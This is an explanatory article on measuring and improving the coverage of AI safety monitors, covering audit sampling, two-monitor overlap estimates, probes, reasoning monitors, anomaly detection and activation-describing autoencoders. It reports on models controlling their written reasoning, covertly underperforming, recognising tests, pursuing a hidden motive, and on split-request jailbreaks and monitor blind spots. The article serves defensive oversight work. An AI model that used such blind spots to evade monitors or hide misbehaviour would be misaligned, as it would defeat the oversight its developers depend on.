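Suppose a monitor leaves 1,000,000 exchanges unflagged in a month. The operator picks 50,000 of them at random and has them reviewed by a language model that catches 80% of real cases. People check whatever the reviewer flags and confirm 6 positives. The estimated number of misses is

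$$\hat{M} = \frac{x}{f\,q} = \frac{6}{0.05 \times 0.8} = 150$$

where $x$ is the number of confirmed positives, $f$ is the share of unflagged traffic reviewed and $q$ is the reviewer's recall. Each positive found stands for 25 misses. If reviewers also confirmed 850 flagged cases, estimated coverage is 850 / (850 + 150) = 0.85.

Because 6 is a small count, another random sample might have turned up 3 or 10. To get a 95% interval, the operator finds the range of averages that could plausibly have produced 6. Samples like this would contain 6 or more detectable positives only 2.5% of the time if the average were 2.20, and 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 13.06. Dividing these averages by 0.04 gives a 95% interval of about 55 to 327 misses, which corresponds to coverage between 0.72 and 0.94.

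The monitor could have missed about 75 cases even if the sample turns up none. With 75 misses, a sample would contain an average of 3 detectable positives (75 × 0.04), but would still contain none about 5% of the time. An empty result rules out more when the sample is larger, as the table shows. The table's second column assumes that the monitor missed 150 cases.

| Share of unflagged traffic reviewed | Positives the reviewer would find on average | Misses still possible if it finds none | Lowest coverage in that case |
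|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.24 | 1,872 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 374 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 6 | 75 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 24 | 19 | 0.98 |

The first row uses a real sampling rate. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part. At that rate, a reviewer in the example would find none of the 150 misses in about 79% of months.

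People need to check the reviewer's flags because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. If the reviewer wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 1,000, the unchecked count would be about 56 rather than 6, which would imply 1,400 misses.

The same reviewer may also have screened the 850 flagged cases before people confirmed them. If it overlooked 20% of the real ones there too, the monitor actually caught about 1,063, and coverage is 0.88 rather than 0.85. In fact, if the reviewer's recall is the same on flagged and unflagged cases, it cancels out:

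$$\frac{850/q}{850/q + 120/q} = \frac{850}{970} = 0.88$$

The 120 is what 6 positives in a 5% sample would imply if the reviewer were perfect. An operator can use this shortcut without knowing $q$, but must assume that the cases the monitor misses are no harder for the reviewer than the cases it catches, which is often doubtful.

An audit covers only the traffic that the operator samples from. METR, an AI safety research group, estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate is for the system in July 2026, before OpenAI expanded it. If a monitor's coverage is 0.85 on eligible traffic, and the behaviour is equally common in the rest, its coverage of all traffic would be 0.64 if 75% is eligible and 0.80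 if 94% is eligible.

Misses are harder to estimate in customer traffic. OpenAI's external version does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, so OpenAI may not have a confirmed count like the 850. Diario TI adds that OpenAI honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can limit how much context the monitor has. An audit of that traffic would be limited in the same way.

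### Blind spots in the review

An operator can measure the reviewer's recall, 80% in the example, by planting known positives in the review queue without marking them. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, its true recall on cases like those is probably between 71% and 87%. This range adds little uncertainty, since the estimate varies only from about 137 to 170 misses.

The error is much larger if the planted cases are easier to catch than the ones the monitor misses. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of planted cases but only 20% of the cases that escaped the monitor. Six positives would then imply 600 misses, and coverage would be 0.59. The operator would still report 0.85, with an interval that doesn't include 0.59.

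Having people read a sample of the exchanges the reviewer passed would not reveal this problem at any affordable scale. If the recall really is 80%, the 50,000 exchanges contain about 7.5 real cases, and the reviewer overlooks 1.5 of them. A person who read 500 of the 50,000 exchanges at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding an overlooked case. If the recall is 20%, the 50,000 exchanges contain about 30 real cases and the reviewer overlooks 24, but the person's chance of finding one of those is still about 21%.

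Reading a model's written reasoning can cause a reviewer to miss cases. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the monitor could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Diario TI suggests that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor. These figures are shares of actions in one incident, so they don't give a recall for other traffic. But if a reviewer had a recall of 1% on some kind of case, an audit of 50,000 sampled exchanges could easily find none even if the monitor had missed thousands across all traffic. An operator can guard against this by having the reviewer score each sampled exchange both with and without the reasoning, and having people check any exchange flagged either time.

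Recall also depends on the reviewing model and its prompt. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra or Luna, though it acknowledged that this was partly because it had optimised the prompt for Sol. An operator who switches to a cheaper reviewer therefore has to measure $q$ again. Otherwise, the estimated number of misses will fall simply because the new reviewer finds fewer of them.

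Having people do the whole review would be safer, but there is usually too much material for them to read. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had to cover about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly \$400,000 using AI to read them and still had doubts about the AI's reliability.

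### Estimating from two monitors

If an operator runs two monitors on the same traffic, the overlap between them gives another estimate, which doesn't require knowing either one's recall. Suppose monitor A finds 200 real cases, monitor B finds 150, and 120 of these are the same cases. B has caught 120 of A's 200, or 60%. If B also catches 60% of all real cases, then its 150 are 60% of the total:

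$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{200 \times 150}{120} = 250$$

The two monitors found 230 different cases between them, so an estimated 20 escaped both. Ecologists call this method *capture-recapture*. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a case that A found than one that A missed. Suppose another 100 cases come through a pathway that neither monitor detects. The real total is now 350, but the estimate stays at 250 because A still finds 200 cases, B finds 150 and the overlap is 120.

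| | Estimated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 250 | 350 |
| Coverage of A | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Coverage of B | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Coverage of A and B together | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The usual 95% interval for these counts runs from about 237 to 262. This narrow range accounts only for chance in which cases each monitor finds, not for cases that neither could have found. Collecting more data would narrow it further without accounting for those cases.

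The estimate is also too low when the monitors merely find the same cases difficult. Suppose there are 200 easy cases, of which each monitor catches 90%, and 200 hard ones, of which each catches 10%. Each finds 180 + 20 = 200 cases. They share 162 of the easy cases and 2 of the hard ones, so the estimate is 200 × 200 / 164 = 244, when the truth is 400. If the operator can sort the cases into the two groups, the method works on each:

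$$\frac{180 \times 180}{162} + \frac{20 \times 20}{2} = 200 + 200 = 400$$

Sorting the cases by family is natural, but the second half of the estimate depends on only 2 cases that both monitors found. With 1 or 3 such cases, that half would have been 400 or 133. Sorting also can't recover a family in which neither monitor finds any cases.

The estimate can also be too high. If A catches 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and B does the reverse, each still finds 200 of the 400 cases, but they share only 36, so the estimate is 1,111. Unconfirmed false alarms also raise the estimate, because two monitors often make different mistakes. In the first example, adding 50 false alarms to each monitor's count, none shared, would raise the estimate from 250 to 417.

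A random audit is closely related to this method. An audit of all traffic, flagged and unflagged, is a second catch in which chance alone determines which cases the operator examines. With a perfect reviewer, the audit would be independent of the monitor by design, and no pathway could be missing from both. An imperfect reviewer, like a second monitor, can miss the same kinds of cases as the first monitor. If the monitor in the earlier example missed 300 more cases of a kind the reviewer never recognises, the audit would still find about 6 positives and the estimate would still be 150 misses, when there are 450.

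The two-monitor estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum when the monitors are likely to share blind spots, as two probes trained on the same examples almost certainly do. The next section covers how to choose a second monitor with different blind spots.

### Reviewing risky traffic more often

An operator can get more information from the same number of reviews by sampling some traffic more heavily. Suppose that 100,000 of the 1,000,000 unflagged exchanges look risky, perhaps because they involve powerful tools or scored just below the monitor's threshold, and that 120 of the 150 misses are among them. The operator splits the 50,000 reviews equally between the risky exchanges and the rest.

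| Group | Exchanges | Reviewed | Positives found | Misses per positive found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100,000 | 25,000 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Other | 900,000 | 25,000 | 1 | 45 | 45 |

In the risky group, the operator reviews a quarter of the exchanges and the reviewer catches 80% of the real cases, so each positive found represents 1 / (0.25 × 0.8) = 5 misses. In the other group, each positive represents 45. The total estimate is 165 misses. Estimates from this design would be correct on average, with a standard error of about 44 misses, compared with 61 for a simple random sample of the same size.

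The operator has to keep the sampling rates and use them in the calculation. Treating the 25 positives as though they came from a simple 5% sample would give 25 × 25 = 625 misses, about four times too many.

The improvement depends on how well the operator can predict which traffic is risky. If a tenth of exchanges were only twice as likely as the rest to contain a miss, even the best division of reviews between the two groups would lower the standard error by less than 1%. A weak clue can still be useful for discovering new problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. But a user whom the model has deceived may not complain, nor will a user who asked for a bomb recipe and received one.

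For the same reason, an operator should never stop sampling the traffic that looks safe. The definition of "risky" reflects the kinds of failure people already know about. A case produced without the monitored signal will tend to score far below the threshold and so end up in the group that looks safe. In the example, finding no positives in the sample from that group would still allow for up to about 135 misses there. If the operator had reviewed only the risky group, the review would set no upper limit on that number.

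### Testing again after each update

A coverage estimate applies to one model, one monitor and one period of traffic. A new version of the model has different activations, so a probe trained on the old version may not work on it. Retraining the probe doesn't guarantee the same coverage, because the new model may produce the behaviour in new ways.

The reviewer may also need retesting. OpenAI says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals, which could make a reviewer that relies on that reasoning less effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

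OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating models and safeguards at each stage, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. This includes checking, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It also acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare, and that rare failures may take a long time to detect.

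The audit in the example can be slow to detect an increase in misses. Suppose it finds 6 positives in the month before an update and 12 in the month after. The estimated number of misses doubles from 150 to 300, but a difference at least this large would occur about 24% of the time if nothing had changed. The second audit would have to find 17 positives for the increase to be statistically significant by the usual test.

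Pooling several months helps only while conditions are stable. Six months with 6 positives each would narrow the interval from 55–327 misses a month to about 105–208. But if the developer updates the model every two months, the pooled figure averages over several models and may not be accurate for any of them.

Before releasing a new model, a developer can estimate how often a problem will occur by testing the model on old conversations. The Decoder describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, keeps the earlier messages and has the unreleased model write its own next response. Researchers count how often the problem occurs in these responses, then compare that rate with the one in real traffic after release.

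A developer could use the same responses to test a monitor. Suppose the developer generates 100,000 of them, a grader that doesn't use the monitor finds 100 real cases, and the monitor flags 60 of those 100. Its recall on cases like these is probably between 50% and 70%. If recall was 85% before the update, the developer has a strong reason to investigate before launch.

This test again depends on how well the grader finds real cases and on which conversations the developer uses. OpenAI had each of five models regenerate the last response in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. OpenAI cautions that old public conversations may not produce the same failures, or the same failure rates, as current private traffic. Agents are harder to test this way because another model has to simulate their tools' responses. OpenAI explains that inconsistencies in those responses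 can reveal that the environment is artificial, and the agent may then behave differently.

The developer therefore still needs an audit after release, preferably larger than usual. If the operator reviewed 20% of unflagged traffic in the months before and after the update, a doubling of misses would raise the number of positives found from 24 to 48 on average. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

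## Combining monitors that miss different cases

A second monitor reduces silent misses only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases could together miss anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### How overlap limits a second monitor

If two monitors miss fractions $a$ and $b$ of real cases, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the fraction that both miss is

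$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If each monitor misses 10% of cases ($a = b = 0.1$) and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second monitor then catches only 45% of the first one's misses, although it catches 90% of all cases.

One shared blind spot is enough to produce a correlation of about this size. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases. Neither can detect a pathway that accounts for 5% of cases, and their other misses are independent. Each then misses 5.3% of the remaining cases, and both miss the same 5.3% of all cases, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. A third monitor of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate to 5.0%, and adding more could not bring it below 5%. If all misses were independent, three monitors would jointly miss only 0.1% of cases.

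A weak monitor can be a better addition than a good one that tends to miss the same cases as the first. If the first monitor misses 10% of cases, adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of cases undetected. Adding a monitor that misses half of all cases, but independently of the first, leaves 5%.

Developers can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap by running both on the same labelled positives. If each misses 20 of 200, they should share about 2 misses if they are independent and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. Smaller sets are much less informative. With 30 cases and the same miss rate, two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would share no misses about 18% of the time. The real overlap is larger than the measured one if both monitors fail on a pathway missing from the test set.

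### Either, both or an average

In the GPT-2 example, a case could be flagged when either monitor flagged it or only when both did, and the choice depended on how serious misses and false alarms were. The formula above also works for false alarms, with false positive rates in place of miss rates. The table assumes that each monitor misses 10% of real cases and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
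|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either flags | 1% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Both flag | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Flagging every case that either monitor flags reduces misses partly because it flags more cases. A single monitor with a lower threshold would also miss fewer cases, so a fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate fixed.

Suppose each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless cases and on 3 for real cases whose signal it can read. The two monitors' scores vary independently, and the operator sets the thresholds so that the whole system flags 1% of harmless cases. The table adds a third rule, which flags a case when the average of the two scores is high.

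| Rule | Missed when both monitors can read the signal | Missed when only one can |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 11% | 33% |
| Both flag | 8% | 90% |
| Average score is high | 3% | 58% |

One monitor alone would miss 25% of the cases whose signal it can read and 99% of the others. Averaging two monitors' scores works best when both can read the signal, because their random errors partly cancel. When only one can, the other's low score pulls the average down, so flagging a case when either monitor's score is high works much better.

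A developer who picks the rule using a test set of familiar cases will therefore tend to choose averaging. If silent misses are the main concern, comparing the rules on case families left out of training makes more sense, because one of the monitors is more likely to fail there.

### Where different misses can come from

Two monitors are likely to miss the same cases if they share training examples, labels or inputs. The table compares five monitors that could be combined with an existing probe.

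| Second monitor | What it may catch | What both may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at another layer | Cases whose signal is weak at the first layer | Forms missing from the shared training examples |
| Probe trained on other case families | Forms that the first probe's examples lacked | Forms missing from both training sets |
| Classifier of the text | Harm that is plain from the words | Cases that the shared labels get wrong |
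| Reviewer of the written reasoning | Plans that the model writes down | Conduct that the model doesn't write about |
| Detector of unusual computation | Pathways that nobody has examples of | Harm produced by computation that resembles normal work |

Reading more layers helps. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a probe on the activations of every layer at once. About 1.4% of the jailbreaks in their test set got past it, and probes that used fewer layers always did worse. But these probes all learned from the same examples, so extra layers can't make up for a kind of attack missing from those examples.

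Training monitors on different data can remove one shared blind spot and leave another. Two of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested were trained on different data. They performed very differently on false answers given in character, but both failed when the true answer broke an instruction.

### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that combines a probe with a text classifier to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

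Anthropic's previous system had two text classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. Attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own, for example by having the model answer in coded terms that made sense only next to the request. Flagging an exchange when either classifier flags its half doesn't help here, because each classifier needs the half it can't see. Anthropic replaced the pair with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request.

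The exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the pair, so the team looked for a monitor that could run on all traffic with less computation. They estimate that a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe scores each token as the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through. This makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training loss at token $t$ by

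$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A token with an average score of −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with a score of 4. The probe can then treat a harmless beginning as harmless at almost no cost, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

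When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The team also paid people to attack each system with eight test questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

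| System | Computation, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation, but its improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares the system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. The team's own version of that original design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two other systems refused less than the last one.

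The ranking by vulnerabilities is also uncertain. Attackers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage text system, attackers would still have found one or none about half the time. The team had also changed the rewards and half the questions since testing the first two systems.

The most relevant test for choosing a second monitor used about 7,000 exchanges that attackers had produced earlier. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a smaller text classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers.

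This supports pairing monitors that read different things, but it doesn't show how much their misses overlap, because a correlation between scores can differ from a correlation between misses. The probe also learned from another text classifier's labels, so it may have picked up some of that classifier's mistakes. Oldfield and Im's finding that the original activations add little suggests that probes and text classifiers often rely on the same information.

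Like the Gemini cascade, this system doesn't catch the cases its probe silently misses. In the bell-curve example, a threshold that sends 5.5% of harmless cases to the text classifier would miss 8% of attacks whose signal the probe can detect and 94.5% of attacks that come by a pathway it can't detect, however good the text classifier was.

### Reviewing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a language model can review it for signs of misbehaviour. This can catch a kind of plan that is missing from a probe's training examples, as long as the monitored model writes the plan down.

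OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable. According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded in controlling what it wrote there 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly on a test.

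OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it has to write down to complete a task. The gap may therefore mostly involve behaviour that needs little or no written reasoning. A probe could be especially useful for such behaviour, because the model still has to compute it in its activations. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

Training a model against a monitor, whether the monitor reads activations or written reasoning, can weaken the signal it depends on.

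### Flagging outputs with unusual causes

A monitor that flags unusual computation doesn't need examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch. Paul Christiano proposed this approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group.

His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Suppose that on a new input, a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake. The model predicts the same images, but for a different reason. The detector should flag that difference.

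More formally, let $f(x)$ measure some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. The developer has a trusted set of inputs on which the output has its normal cause. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the normal causes account for, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average over the trusted set. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs. But a model may handle a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a new way.

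If this worked, it could reveal an alternative pathway the first time the model used it. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation of a model's behaviour, and that finding such explanations might be impossible.

Researchers have tested simpler versions. A common one measures how far an activation $h$ is from the trusted ones:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

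Here $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ describes how trusted activations vary. In this *Mahalanobis distance*, a deviation of 3 in a number that usually varies by 1 counts for more than a deviation of 10 in a number that usually varies by 10.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from the first group, and then had to flag uses of the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

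No detector worked for every task and model. On addition, the best detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for both models. On questions about whether a city's population exceeded some number, the best result was 0.99 for Mistral but only 0.58 for Llama, although Llama had learned the faulty rule on that task. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the best results were 0.76 and 0.74. These figures are optimistic because each is the best of many combinations of detector and layer.

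EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test, which used only two names, Alice and Bob. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder, which suggests that the detectors had partly recognised an unfamiliar name rather than an unfamiliar way of answering.

The experiments also tested whether different detectors could make up for one another's failures. Detectors that read activations tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. Other detectors used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. One of these had a correlation of only 0.60 with an activation-based detector. These figures compare performance across tasks and layers, so they don't measure whether two detectors miss the same individual cases.

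Combining activations with the less similar signal, attribution estimates, still didn't improve on activations alone. On Mistral, EleutherAI reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.805 for the same distance on attribution estimates. Merging the activations and attribution estimates gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. The attribution methods did notably better on one task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, so flagging a case when either detector flags it might have helped there.

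*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods, the most mechanistic part of the project, consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

Even a perfect detector of unusual computation would raise many false alarms, because most unusual cases are harmless. If 2% of traffic involves something new but harmless, and 0.01% involves a new kind of misbehaviour, the detector would flag 200 harmless cases for each harmful one. Such a detector is therefore better for choosing cases to review than for blocking answers.

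### Describing activations in words

Anthropic has a newer way to look for things that nobody thought to train a probe for. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

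$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $V$ writes the description and $R$ rebuilds the activation. The descriptions have to carry information about the activation, or the second copy couldn't rebuild it. The NLAs that the team evaluated reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text, which gave the descriptions a readable style that mostly lasted through the later training.

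NLAs have helped explain behaviour that Anthropic hadn't anticipated, and so would have had no reason to train a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the team to search for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and they found some.

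The team also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. They checked whether the NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript ever referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested.

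An NLA can also miss what the written reasoning shows. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's reasoning than in the NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this happened because they sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. If signs of the suspicion appear at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 will include one only 39% of the time. Reading both the reasoning and the activations would therefore catch more than reading either alone.

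The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions include made-up details. One description of a prompt about a hungry rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Claims about a text's general theme are right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check a claim about the prompt by reading it, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects that way, so the team looks for other evidence, such as the training examples in the Russian case.

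NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. The team considers longer transcripts impractical to read in full. NLAs are better suited to investigating a sample of traffic or cases that another monitor has flagged. If the descriptions reveal a recurring problem, the developer can label examples of it and train a probe, which takes little compute to run, to check all traffic for it.

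### How much to expect from reading a model's internals

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability alone will not reliably find deceptive AI. He didn't expect methods that study only a model's behaviour to be reliable either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

Christiano thought that a successful form of anomaly detection could flag when a model that had behaved well for strategic reasons turned against its developers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA might describe an activation honestly even if the model would lie, because the NLA's training rewards complete descriptions.

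The results so far fit Nanda's view better. In an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, AI auditors with NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without NLAs found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs clearly helped, but the auditors using them still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

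Nanda's case for layering monitors depends on why they miss cases. If the misses are accidents of training data and design, monitors that read different things should miss different cases, and a weak monitor can be worth adding. But a model that was trying to avoid detection might get past several monitors in the same episode. Their misses would then be highly correlated, and tests on models that weren't trying to hide anything would not reveal the correlation.
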